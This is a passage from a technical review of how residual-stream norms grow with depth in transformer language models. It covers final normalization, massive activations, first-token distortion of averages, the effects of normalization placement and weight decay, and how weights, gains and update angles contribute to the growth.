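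Final normalization can also affect angles. RMSNorm with equal gains only rescales a vector, but unequal gains also turn it. For example, if one coordinate supplies half of the squared norm and has a gain of 0.05, while all the others have a gain of 1, the vector turns by 42 degrees. Gains may well be this uneven. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes suppressed LayerNorm gains on large coordinates in a 51-million-parameter model, although this result doesn't specifically concern the final normalization.

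The last angle in *Inverse Depth Scaling* calls for the same caution as the last norm, because Liu and colleagues computed both from the library's hidden states. The large changes they report for the last layer may therefore come partly from the final normalization, though the first-layer changes can't. The normalization also doesn't always produce a large turn. In the OPT models, measured with the same procedure, the last layer doesn't turn the stream by a large angle on average.

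Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, excludes the final layer from one set of angle measurements. Guda rotated part of the stream early in the network and tracked the angle between that part and its original direction. In Mistral 7B, the angle was 0.59 degrees at the second-to-last layer and 39.48 degrees at the last. Guda attributes the jump to the model's output projection. Final normalization could also contribute if Guda read the last state after normalization.

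Aubry and colleagues also include the final normalization in the last layer, and their expodistance is even more sensitive to the last reading. Suppose the first 35 layers of a 36-layer model each have a growth factor of exactly 1.045. If the last reading fell by more than about 7% or rose by more than about 20%, the expodistance would exceed 0.23, the value for a linear curve that rises 4.9-fold over 36 layers. It could be well below 0.23 only if the gains almost exactly offset the rescaling, or if the code differed from the published definition.

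### The last layers without final normalization

Measurements taken before the final normalization differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the norm rises at an increasing rate to the end. Lawson and colleagues also report increasing mean norms for Pythia, while the 2023 survey found that the norm falls in some EleutherAI models. A final normalization could change only the last point, so it can't explain a fall that extends over two layers.

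Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B make updates that are large relative to the residual stream. Such updates can increase or decrease the stream's norm, depending on their direction. The clearest examples of late layers cancelling part of the stream come from the first token.

### The first token's plateau

In GPT2-XL, the norm of the end-of-text marker at the first position jumps far above the norms at other positions in the early layers, levels off through most of the network and falls near the end. Its growth factor drops below 1 after layer 35. The researchers saw the same pattern at padding positions.

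They attribute the fall to the first position being unable to attend to any other. If every text begins with the same marker, the stream at that position is the same for every text. A later layer can then learn the fixed vector that cancels it, without having to estimate its length. They apply the same argument to padding positions, which they say also can't attend elsewhere. The argument doesn't explain why the norm rises in the first place.

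They also suspect that such tokens explain an earlier plot of the largest absolute value in the residual streams of two small models. In a six-layer model with 19 million parameters, this value peaks at about 350 in the middle of the network. In a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, it stays near 600 for several layers before declining.

Later work calls these extreme entries massive activations. They occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions, mostly the first token and delimiters such as punctuation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the three largest coordinates through Llama and Qwen models and found the same rise, plateau and fall. By examining each sublayer's own update, they identified the layers responsible:

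| Model | Layers | Layers that add the large values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The Llama models also cancel the large values late, in layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, the fall happens in the same layer as the possible artifact from final normalization. But the fall is real, because the late sublayers write values of matching size and opposite sign.

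The MLP sublayer is the main source of the jump. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that its output in an affected coordinate is approximately

λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a constant set by the weights. Since h has length √D, this equals λD cos² θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. With a width of 4,096, an input with a cosine of 0.9 produces an output about 3,300 times as large as an input with a cosine of 0.016, which is typical of a random direction. A sublayer can therefore add an enormous vector for one token and a small one for the next, even though both inputs have the same length. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together.

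Massive activations plateau between the first and last layers because the residual stream is additive and the sublayers there typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the residual connections, the additions that carry the stream from layer to layer. The large values still appeared in early layers but largely failed to persist through the network.

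The late fall does not occur in every model. In the pre-norm baseline of *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a study of alternative ways to combine layer outputs, massive activations appear after layer 7 and keep rising before the output.

These results also change the explanation of the first token's curve. A delimiter in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens, so its stream isn't predictable in the way the survey describes. But Sun and colleagues found that normalization turns any stream with massive activations into a nearly constant vector, because a few coordinates outweigh the rest. The jump therefore makes these tokens' streams predictable. Later sublayers receive almost the same input whatever the text, which makes cancellation easy.

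### How one token distorts the average

Suppose a prompt has six tokens. The residual stream norms of five of them grow by 4.5% per layer from layer 5 onward, and the first token's norm plateaus at 3,000.

| Layer | Norm of each ordinary token | Norm of the first token | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 3,000 | 542 |
| 23 | 110 | 3,000 | 592 |
| 41 | 244 | 3,000 | 703 |
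| 48 | 332 | 300 | 327 |

Between layers 5 and 41, the mean norm grows by only 0.7% per layer. It then falls by more than half, although the norms of five of the six tokens are still growing. Averaging the logarithms gives 3.7% per layer, which is much closer but still too low. The median gives the correct 4.5%.

The error is much smaller in a long text. With 1,023 ordinary tokens after the first, the mean norm grows by 4.4% per layer over the same range. A large first-token norm therefore distorts the mean mainly in short prompts and in models where that norm is exceptionally large.

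Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give a real example of this distortion. They averaged the streams over all positions in each passage and measured how similar these averages were from layer to layer. Their reference was the similarity expected if every layer wrote an unrelated update. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the norm at the first position peaks at 310× at layer 2, their measure of effective depth was 24% below the reference. Leaving out the first token increased the gap to 41%. In Gemma 3 12B, where the peak is only 11×, the measure was about 17% above the reference, but 27% to 42% below it once they controlled for the first position or for extreme values.

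Leaving out the first position may not be enough to keep unusually large norms from distorting an average. In Pythia 410M, 0.4% of tokens barely change direction after the early layers, as would be expected if their residual streams were too long for ordinary updates to turn. That is about 8,000 tokens, but *Inverse Depth Scaling* used only 4,800 documents, so the group probably includes more than the first token of each. Liu and colleagues put the share of such tokens in OPT-13B at 1.3%. McClendon and colleagues also found that the position with the largest activations is not always the first and varies between training runs. Researchers should therefore check every position for unusually large norms before averaging.

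### When a few coordinates dominate the norm

The norm can also be misleading for a single token. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream stays at 1,000 while the norm of the other coordinates grows nearly fivefold, from 50 to 244. The total norm rises by less than 3%, from 1,001 to 1,029.

The share of the norm that comes from these coordinates varies between models. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest coordinate at the affected token in their 51-million-parameter model, the root-mean-square of the entries changed by only about 5%. The norm is proportional to this quantity, so the coordinate accounted for about 10% of the squared norm. But this model has many large coordinates of similar size. In the fully trained Pythia 410M, which has a width of 1,024, the few largest coordinates are each at least about 17 times as large as any other. If there are three of them, they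 account for at least 46% of the squared norm, and probably much more, since the 46% assumes that all the other coordinates are as large as the fourth.

Guda ran 40 prompts on each of seven models, with widths between 2,304 and 8,192, and measured how much the norm varied between prompts at each layer. Averaged over layers, the standard deviation was 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean norm. This was 2.3 to 3.2 times the variation expected from vectors with independent Gaussian entries, but still small. The prompts called for short, constrained answers, so more varied text might give a wider spread.

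This small spread supports the survey's suggestion that a model could predict the LayerNorm scale. If norms vary by only 3%, a sublayer calibrated to the average norm can remove an unwanted component with an error of about 3%.

The measurements don't show how evenly the norm is distributed across coordinates. Norms can be similar across prompts because thousands of small contributions average out, or because a few large coordinates are nearly the same for every prompt. For example, if one coordinate is always 1,000 and the rest of the stream has a norm of 300, changing the norm of the rest by 20% changes the total norm by less than 2%. Guda notes, citing earlier work, that massive activations contribute disproportionately to the norm but vary little between inputs.

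To tell these cases apart, researchers can report the share of the squared norm in the largest coordinates at each layer, and plot the norm with and without those coordinates. They should remove the same coordinates at every layer, because choosing new ones at each layer could itself change the growth rate. If the two curves have the same slope on a logarithmic axis, the growth rate doesn't depend on those few coordinates.

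## Growth over training: checkpoints and controlled runs

Aubry and colleagues found that the layers of untrained language models add updates of nearly equal length. Their straightness score averages 6.54 for these models, which lies between the 3.5 and 8.9 that updates at right angles to each other would give in models with 12 and 80 layers. The norm in untrained models therefore probably grows with the square root of depth, as theory predicts.

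Training makes the stream's path straighter and lowers the average score to 4.25. If every step had length 1, a path with this score would end about 1.5 times as far from the embedding as a path with the same number of steps and a score of 6.54. But equal steps give at most linear growth, so to produce exponential growth, training must also change how the updates' sizes or angles vary with depth.

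Training doesn't have this effect on every residual network. ResNets, a family of image classifiers, also add each block's output to a running total, but Aubry and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained ResNets still had steps of nearly equal length. Training a network with residual connections is therefore not enough to explain exponential growth in language models.

The Jacobians of trained and untrained transformers also differ. Normalization divides by the stream's length, so if the weights have the same scale in every layer, a sublayer should respond less to a small change in the stream as the stream grows. In untrained transformers, the Jacobians' leading singular values tend to fall with depth. Aubry and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in trained models, so larger weights or gains in later layers may be offsetting the stream's growth.

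### The change in shape across checkpoints

Researchers can see when the growth appears by measuring the same model at different points in its training. The Pythia models suit this because EleutherAI released about 150 checkpoints for each. A full run has 143,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

Aubry and colleagues plotted the norm against depth at several checkpoints. They describe "log-like" growth early in training, which later becomes "exponential-like", particularly in layers 5 to 20. They don't say at which training step the shape changes. "Log-like" can describe any curve that rises quickly and then flattens, including the square-root curve expected at initialization.

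The change from a flattening curve to one that bends upward is better evidence of a new growth law than the shape of the late curve alone. The norm in Pythia 6.9B grows by about 5.6% per layer on average, which compounds to only a 2.3-fold rise over 15 layers. A straight line with the same endpoints would be at most 9% above the exponential, and a square-root curve at most 17%. The late curve could therefore be closer to linear than the term "exponential-like" suggests.

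Aubry and colleagues also tracked expodistance over training, using 100 questions from the MMLU benchmark. Their 11-layer windows are too short to show when the change happened, because expodistance would be low even if the norm followed a square-root law starting near zero. It would be about 0.05 in a window centered on layer 15 and about 0.01 in one centered on layer 30.

Log growth at individual layers would show the change more clearly. Under a square-root law that starts near zero, log growth falls from about 0.1 at layer 5 to 0.025 at layer 20, whereas under an exponential it is the same at both layers. Plotting both values against the training step would show whether and when they converge.

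The first token complicates such comparisons because its norm changes differently over training from those of other tokens. McClendon and colleagues followed the token with the massive activations in Pythia 410M. The three coordinates that eventually dominate it are already its largest by about step 4,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the token's squared norm rises from 55% to 99%, while the norm itself peaks and then declines. Removing them would leave about two-thirds of the norm at step 16,000 but only a tenth at step 143,000.

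The curve of the norm averaged over all positions can therefore change shape between checkpoints even when the norms of ordinary tokens grow at the same rate.

### Post-LN, Pre-LN and Peri-LN

Checkpoints show when growth appears, but they can't identify which design choice is responsible, because all the weights change between checkpoints. To find out, researchers train several models with the same data and settings except for one feature.

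Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compared different placements of normalization. They trained models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The two smaller models have 24 layers and the largest has 32. They trained each size with Post-LN (post-norm), Pre-LN (pre-norm) and Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. Every run used 30 billion tokens and a weight decay of 0.033, and most used RMSNorm. They then measured the size and variance of the residual stream's entries on 1,000 samples from WikiText.

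| Design | Variance by layer at initialization | Variance by layer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | nearly constant | nearly constant |
| Pre-LN | roughly linear rise | steep rise, described as exponential |
| Peri-LN | roughly linear rise, by their formula | moderate rise, described as roughly linear |

They report the same trends at all three sizes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, the steep rise had appeared by 6.3 billion tokens, about a fifth of the way through training. That is roughly 3,000 steps at their batch size, which is almost the same as Pythia's. If Pythia developed at the same pace, the rise would appear within about the first 2% of its training, but this is only a rough guide because the models and training settings differ.

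Kim and colleagues use "exponential" for both the rise in variance from layer to layer and its increase over the course of training. They don't fit a curve to either or give a growth factor. They attribute the growth to Pre-LN, which doesn't normalize a sublayer's output, so any large output enters the stream and stays there. This explains why the stream gets large, but not why it would grow by a constant factor per layer. If training enlarged every layer's outputs equally, the variance would still grow only linearly or quadratically with depth.

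They also connect the exponential rise with massive activations. But massive activations typically jump at a few layers and then plateau, so the growth factor is high at those layers and near 1 at the rest, rather than constant as exponential growth requires.

The comparison between Pre-LN and Peri-LN is still informative, because both used the same learning rate, data and weight decay. The steep rise in Pre-LN disappeared when Kim and colleagues normalized the sublayers' outputs, so it probably depends on sublayers being able to add longer updates. However, the standard Peri-LN model also normalizes the embedding, which Pre-LN does not.

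For Peri-LN, they give the approximation

Var(x_{l+1}) ≈ Var(x_l) + β_0

where β_0 is the nearly constant variance of a normalized output. This assumes that the update is roughly at a right angle to the stream. In a 24-layer model with all gains at their initial value of 1, the embedding has variance 1 and each of the 48 sublayers adds 1, so the final variance is about 49 and the norm grows 7-fold. The norm in GPT2-XL also grows about 7-fold. Peri-LN can therefore have as much total growth as a pre-norm model, with most of it in the early layers. In this example, the growth factor per layer falls from 1.73 to 1.02.

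Output normalization doesn't guarantee linear growth after training, because the model learns the gains. If the gains grew by 4.5% per layer, so would the updates, and the norm could grow exponentially in Peri-LN too. Kim and colleagues found that in the 400-million-parameter model, the output gains start near 1 and come to vary with depth. In a separate experiment, they froze the gains at 1 and left out the embedding normalization. This version had a lower loss and fewer gradient spikes than Pre-LN, although learned gains were slightly better.

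The learning rate may limit how far the Pre-LN result applies to other models. Kim and colleagues chose the rate at which Pre-LN performed best and repeated each run with five random seeds. Two of the five Pre-LN runs with 400 million parameters diverged, as did three of the five with 3.2 billion, but no Peri-LN run did. Training this close to instability may make variance rise more steeply than it would at a lower learning rate.

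### Runs with different numbers of layers

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compares models of different depths at fixed width, which the published models don't allow. The researchers trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and kept the other architectural settings the same, so the parameter count rose from 900 million to 2.3 billion. They tried several learning rates at each depth and kept the best. The variance at the last layer was substantially higher in the deeper models.

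This is evidence against the idea that deeper models spread the same total growth over more layers. If they did, and all four models started with similar norms, the last-layer variance would be about the same in all four. But the increase doesn't identify the growth law. If the norm starts near zero, going from 12 to 32 layers would raise the variance 2.7-fold if the norm grows with the square root of depth, and 7.1-fold if it grows linearly. Exponential norm growth of 4.5% per layer would raise the variance 5.8-fold, which is between the other two.

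The researchers also plotted the variance at every layer during training, and it rises with depth in all four models. They fit no growth law to these curves. They call variance growth in pre-norm models "sub-exponential" in the introduction and exponential later, citing *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* both times. Their own theorem gives an exponential upper bound, but for a simplified network without normalization, in which an update doubles when the stream doubles. They call this network an abstract proxy for a transformer.

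In two further runs, with 16 and 32 layers, they measured the variance of the attention and MLP updates separately. The variance of the MLP updates rose faster during training and more strongly with depth than that of the attention updates, but both grew only moderately compared with the variance of the residual stream. The researchers suggest that the residual connections may contribute much of the accumulated variance.

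A residual connection copies the stream unchanged, so it adds no variance, but it preserves what earlier layers wrote, which is enough to explain the contrast. Suppose the variance of each layer's update rises from 1 to 2 over 32 layers, and the updates are at right angles to a stream that starts with variance 1. The stream's variance then grows to 49, but the growth factor of its norm falls from 1.41 at the first layer to 1.02 at the last, so the growth is far from exponential.

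Exponential growth at fixed angles requires updates that grow as fast as the stream, so the moderate growth of the updates in these two models is evidence against it. The runs lasted only about 1,500 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, so the update sizes may still have been different from those in a fully trained model.

Averaging over tokens could also hide part of the growth. The researchers compute the variance of each token's stream and take the mean, which gives a token with a very large norm more weight than averaging the norms would. For example, if the first token in a text of 1,024 tokens has a constant norm of 3,000 and the others grow from 50 to 244 between layers 5 and 41, the first token hardly affects the growth rate of the mean norm. But the mean variance grows by only 5.1% per layer, rather than the 9.2% it would without the first token, because that token accounts for 78% of the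 total at layer 5.

The researchers checked whether extreme values caused the growth. For each coordinate, they computed the kurtosis across tokens, which is high when a few tokens have values far from the rest. Kurtosis was higher in the early layers than in the deep ones, so they concluded that outliers don't drive the increase in variance. A first token with a constant norm would produce this pattern, because it would stand out less as the other tokens' norms grew with depth. The result supports the view that ordinary tokens account for the growth.

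### Other design choices

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports only the last layer's variance for most of its controlled runs. These runs show what changes the final size of the residual stream, but not what changes its growth rate. In a 16-layer model, smaller initial weights in some layers reduced the last-layer variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, which lowers the standard deviation by 18%. The initial scale therefore still had some effect after training, but the loss barely changed.

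Changes to the architecture had larger effects. When all attention heads shared one set of keys and values, the vectors a head uses to find and copy information, the variance was half as large as with separate sets. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs, had about one-sixth of the variance of an ordinary model in one comparison and one-third in another, so their norms were about 59% and 42% lower.

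Models trained on longer sequences also had lower variance, but the researchers trained them for fewer steps to keep the amount of computation constant. The run with 256-token sequences had 32 times as many steps as the one with 8,192-token sequences. Since variance increases over training in pre-norm models, some of the difference could come from the number of steps and from where each run was in its schedule.

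### Weight decay

Weight decay plausibly influences norm growth because it shrinks the weights, while normalization lets the stream and updates grow together with little effect on the predictions. At each training step, AdamW, a widely used optimizer, multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the learned change, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

The 2023 survey gives the weight decay λ as 0.1 for OPT and GPT-Neo and 0.01 for Pythia. If weight decay slowed the growth, the norm should grow faster in Pythia, all else being equal. But these families also differ in other ways, and the survey has no growth factors for them.

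The coefficients may not be comparable, because the strength of the decay also depends on the learning rate. McClendon and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, while Kim and colleagues used λ = 0.033 with a peak of 0.002. If both used AdamW-style decay, it shrank the weights by almost the same fraction per step at the peak learning rate, 0.0060% and 0.0066% respectively, despite the threefold difference in λ.

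Two sets of controlled runs avoid these problems. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with five values of λ, the weight decay strength, and kept everything else the same. The last-layer variance fell consistently as λ increased. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 15.63 without weight decay to 14.83 at λ = 0.1, then worsened to 15.55 at λ = 1. At λ = 3 it was 773, so the model had essentially failed to learn. The variance was below 25 at both λ = 1 and λ = 3, which shows that a small norm isn't a sign of a good model.

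McClendon and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by continuing training from a checkpoint of their 51-million-parameter model, taken near the point where its massive activation was largest. They trained for 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same data in the same order. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual decreasing schedule. Weight decay therefore caused the decline, although the measurements come from the token with the massive activations and may not apply to ordinary tokens.

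They also repeated the experiment with λ between 0.05 and 0.4. The largest activation peaked earlier under stronger decay, and its peak was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so doubling λ lowered it by about 30%. If this relationship extended to λ = 0.01, the peak would be 3.2 times as high as at λ = 0.1. That is a large extrapolation from one coordinate of one token in a small model, and it doesn't predict how the norms of OPT and Pythia compare.

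Weight decay can reduce an activation without shrinking the weights that write it. At λ = 0.1, the norm of the weights that write the massive activation rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined. The activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues couldn't establish why. From the weight norms alone, the activation would have seemed to be still growing.

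The normalization gains are another complication, since training code often exempts them from weight decay. The gains multiply the sublayer's input, so doubling them all in a ReLU MLP without biases doubles its update. A model could offset some of the decay in its weight matrices by raising its gains. LayerNorm gains normally start at 1. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the typical gain ended at about 1.25, while the gains of the eight largest coordinates were between 0.65 and 0.84. In a ReLU MLP, gains of 1.25 would make up for a 20% reduction in the first weight matrix.

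Weight decay could have a clear effect on the size of the stream without changing its growth rate. If stronger weight decay halves the embedding and every update, the norm might rise from 50 to 244 over 36 layers instead of from 100 to 488. The last-layer variance would be a quarter as large, but the growth factor would still be 1.045 per layer. Weight decay changes the growth rate only if it shrinks the embedding and the updates, or earlier and later updates, by different proportions.

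Layer-by-layer norms at different values of λ are not reported for either set of runs, so the effect of weight decay on the growth rate remains unknown. The 1.2-billion-parameter models include one trained at λ = 0.01 and one at λ = 0.1, the values the survey gives for Pythia and OPT. Measuring log growth at each layer of those two models would separate the effect of weight decay from the other differences between the Pythia and OPT families.

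## Weights and sublayer outputs: the source of the growth

Normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same length, so later updates can be longer only because of the weights or the stream's direction. The 2023 survey considers one possible explanation of each kind for GPT2-XL. Training may have given later layers larger weights or gains, which produce longer outputs whatever the input. Alternatively, some hidden property of the stream may change with depth, survive normalization and make sublayers produce longer outputs.

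The researchers suggest the number of features as such a property, where a feature is a pattern that some neuron detects. They construct two inputs of length 1, one with a single feature and one with two. Two detector neurons receive the values (200, 0) from the first input and (100, 100) from the second. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns these into (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so the input with more features produces the longer output. (The survey gives the first output as (1, 0), but the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.)

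GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, would reverse this result. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so the two outputs would have lengths of 200 and 141. The example shows that an input's direction can affect the size of an update, but not that more features make GPT-2's updates longer.

The researchers tried to separate the candidate explanations by giving every layer inputs that don't depend on depth. If the outputs still grow at the observed rate, the weights are enough to explain the growth. Otherwise, the result is hard to interpret, because a sublayer may respond differently to artificial inputs than to real ones.

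### Attention weights in GPT2-XL

Both the attention and MLP updates grow in GPT2-XL. The MLP updates have larger norms, and after the first few layers they grow by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. The attention updates grow more slowly than this from around layer 30. They probably grow more slowly than the stream even before that point, because their norms divided by 1.045^N decrease across the layers. The MLPs must therefore supply most of the late growth.

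Each attention sublayer in GPT2-XL has 25 heads. A head takes a weighted average of the normalized streams at its own and earlier positions and multiplies it by a value-output matrix, W_OV, which determines what the head writes. The researchers measured the Frobenius norm of each W_OV, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm predicts the size of the output for random inputs. If the entries of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

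mean of ‖Wx‖² = ‖W‖_F²

This relationship is a theorem, though the researchers found it by experiment and wondered whether it could be proved. Normalizing x to a fixed length hardly changes the relationship in 1,600 dimensions.

The Frobenius norms of the heads' matrices rise approximately exponentially, at the same rate as the norm of the attention update. The norm of a single head's matrix is close to the norm of the whole update. The sublayer's output bias is negligible until the final layers. These results support the idea that larger weights cause the growth in attention updates.

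The sizes match less well. When the researchers applied all 25 matrices to the same random input and added the results, the sum was about five times as long as the real attention update. Unrelated heads would give this result, since 25 unrelated vectors of equal length have a sum √25 = 5 times as long as each of them. Something in the real model must therefore shorten the output. The researchers suggest that heads may attend mostly to the first token and write little for it. If 80% of the attention went to a token for which the heads write almost nothing, the output would shrink to a fifth of its length. Averaging evenly over 25 unrelated positions would have the same effect. Larger weights explain the growth rate of the attention updates only if this reduction is about the same in every layer, which the researchers did not measure.

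The weights that grow could also be the normalization gains, because the software had folded the gains into W_OV. But earlier measurements that the survey cites suggest that the growth is in the matrices that write to the residual stream. The norms of the attention and MLP output matrices increased with depth, while those of the query, key and MLP input matrices were stable.

### MLP weights and active neurons

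For the MLPs, the researchers drew random vectors, normalized them and fed them into every layer. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, the same rate as the real MLP updates. This is the survey's most direct evidence for larger weights, because the inputs had the same distribution at every layer.

But growth of 4.5% per step is only a 1.77-fold rise over 13 steps, and a straight line with the same endpoints would be at most 4% above the exponential. The test therefore supports the growth rate but can't show that the growth is exponential. It also covers only about a third of the range from layer 5 to layer 41.

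No single MLP weight norm grows at this rate. The measurements covered the norms of the input matrix, of its product with the output matrix, and of the biases. The first two grow with depth, but much more slowly than a factor of 1.045 per layer, and the norm of the output bias stays small and flat.

They found that an increase in the number of active neurons explains at least part of the missing growth. Each MLP in GPT2-XL has 6,400 neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input plus a bias. GELU passes on positive sums and nearly blocks negative ones. From layer 5 to about layer 20, the share of active neurons, meaning those with positive sums, rises roughly exponentially, by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. The share rises this way for both real and random inputs, so this rise is also a property of the layers' weights and biases.

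Such a change can be hidden in the norms because they don't depend on signs. Suppose every neuron has a bias of −2 and random inputs give weighted sums with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of the neurons are active. Raising the bias to −1.5 makes 6.7% active, almost three times as many, even though it reduces the norm of the biases by a quarter.

The effect on the update depends on the directions in which the active neurons write. If the directions are unrelated, the output's norm grows with the square root of the number of active neurons, so 4.5% more of them per layer lengthen the output by about 2.2% per layer, which is half of the log growth. The slower rise in the weight norms could account for the other half, or the active neurons could write in similar directions. The survey does not measure these contributions separately.

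The two main MLP results also apply to different layers. The share of active neurons rises exponentially up to about layer 20, while the random-input test matches the real growth rate from layer 30 onward. The rise in active neurons therefore doesn't explain the growth after layer 30, where the evidence for larger weights is clearest. Neither result covers the roughly ten layers in between.

Random vectors are also a poor substitute for real streams, because they activate about four times as many neurons and produce much larger outputs. Randomly selected streams from real runs also activated a far smaller share of neurons than random vectors did. An MLP can thus produce updates of very different sizes for inputs of the same length, as the hidden-property explanation requires. But that explanation also requires the property to change steadily with depth, and the survey found no property of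 the stream that does. The researchers conclude that much of the growth comes from the weights, but say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

A sharper test would take normalized streams from real text and swap them between nearby layers. If larger weights cause the growth, the same streams should produce longer updates in later layers. If a property of the stream causes it, streams taken from later layers should produce longer updates in the same layer.

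### The angle between updates and the stream

The growth rate also depends on how closely the updates align with the stream. The researchers expected the standard deviations to combine as they do for independent random vectors, which is the right-angle case of the norm identity. That assumption gave far too little growth and perfect alignment gave far too much, so they concluded that the updates in GPT2-XL must point partly along the stream.

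The alignment need not be strong. For a given relative update size r, the identity gives the cosine needed for a growth factor of 1.045:

| Relative update size | Cosine needed for 4.5% growth |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |

A cosine of 0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, close to a right angle. But it is five times the typical cosine between unrelated directions in 1,600 dimensions, so training must have produced it.

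The researchers inferred the alignment from the norms and did not measure the cosine itself. Their norm plot also casts doubt on the size of the shortfall, because it shows MLP updates with a norm of about 10 when the stream's norm is about 30, and about 100 when the stream's norm is just over 200. Updates of those relative sizes would lengthen the stream by 5% to 12% per layer even at right angles to it. These are rough readings from the first and last layers, and the MLP updates become shorter relative to the stream after the first layers, so the shortfall may well be real in the middle layers. The survey doesn't give the update sizes needed to check this.

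The alignment may differ in other models. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the updates probably point slightly against the stream, and are about 0.46 times as long as the stream if the norm grows by 4.5% per layer.

### Gains and weight norms in newer models

*LayerRoPE* examines 16 open models from nine families and provides evidence that later layers have larger gains. In Llama 2 7B, the gains in front of the MLPs rise almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same curve. The MLP gains also change systematically with depth in most of the other models, except Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. In Phi-2, the direction of the gains changes clearly but their size does not. The gains in front of attention show no clear trend in any of the pre-norm models.

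In a 24-layer pre-norm model trained for *LayerRoPE*, the input gains roughly double from the first layer to the last, an average rise of 3.1% per layer. The updates could grow faster than this, because Llama-style MLPs multiply two functions of the same input, so doubling the input can roughly quadruple the output. Quadrupling over 24 layers is an average rise of 6.2% per layer, enough for substantial growth if the other weights stay the same.

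In GPT2-XL, rising gains can't fully explain the growth in MLP outputs. The researchers measured the input matrix with the gains folded in, and its norm still grew much more slowly than a factor of 1.045 per layer.

A controlled run in *LayerRoPE* gives stronger evidence that training raises the gains. In this 24-layer model, a fixed factor shrinks the normalized input more at each successive layer, down to 0.20 of its original size at the last. The learned gains largely offset this shrinkage. At the attention input, the gain multiplied by the fixed factor never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value, so the learned gain at the last layer must have been at least 3.7 times the first layer's.

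Weight matrices also grow with depth in mixture-of-experts models. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the typical size of the entries in the experts' matrices. In most models, this size varies in the first layers, rises through the middle and dips slightly near the end. They found a general rise with depth both in their own models and in open models such as Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

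The rise is much too small to explain growth of several percent per layer. In Wang and colleagues' 20-layer model with 3 billion parameters, the typical entry goes from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last, or about 0.5% per layer. An input passes through more than one matrix in an expert, which multiplies the effect, but even three matrices would give only about 1.5% per layer. The remaining growth would have to come from gains, attention, active neurons or the direction of the updates. Wang and colleagues did not measure the stream's norm, so its actual growth in this model is unknown.

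In their checkpoints, the weights start with the same scale in every layer, and a stable rise with depth appears after about 4,000 steps, despite a weight decay of 0.1. Wang and colleagues then doubled the number of layers by placing a second copy of the network after the first, which created a 9% drop in weight size where the copies met. After 16,000 more steps, the drop was less than 2%. Duplicating each layer in place instead kept the rise intact and led to a lower loss. The weight sizes may not explain the difference in loss, because stacking a second copy also puts early layers after late ones, which disrupts what the layers compute.

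### Relative update size in Llama 3.1 70B

The relative update size in Llama 3.1 70B is fairly steady until near the middle of the network, where Csordás and colleagues found a drop that is largest for attention. In absolute terms, the sublayer outputs grow more slowly than the stream.

This is hard to reconcile with a single growth rate unless the angle between the updates and the stream changes to compensate. Csordás and colleagues found that the angle changes at the same depth. The cosine between the updates and the stream is mostly positive for a short early phase, but in the rest of the first half the updates tend to point against the stream. Around the middle, the cosine switches sharply to positive, and the layers start to reinforce what the stream already contains.

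The rise in cosine helps sustain the growth, but the rate would stay constant only if this rise almost exactly offset the fall in relative update size. Suppose the relative update size falls from 0.30 to 0.15. To keep the growth at 4.5%, the cosine would have to rise from 0 to 0.23. If it rose only to 0.10, the growth rate would fall to 2.6%, and if it rose to 0.40, the rate would increase to 6.9%. Nothing in the architecture links the angle and the update size in this way, so the growth rate is more likely to change near the middle than to stay constant. Csordás and colleagues plot these quantities but don't calculate growth factors from them.

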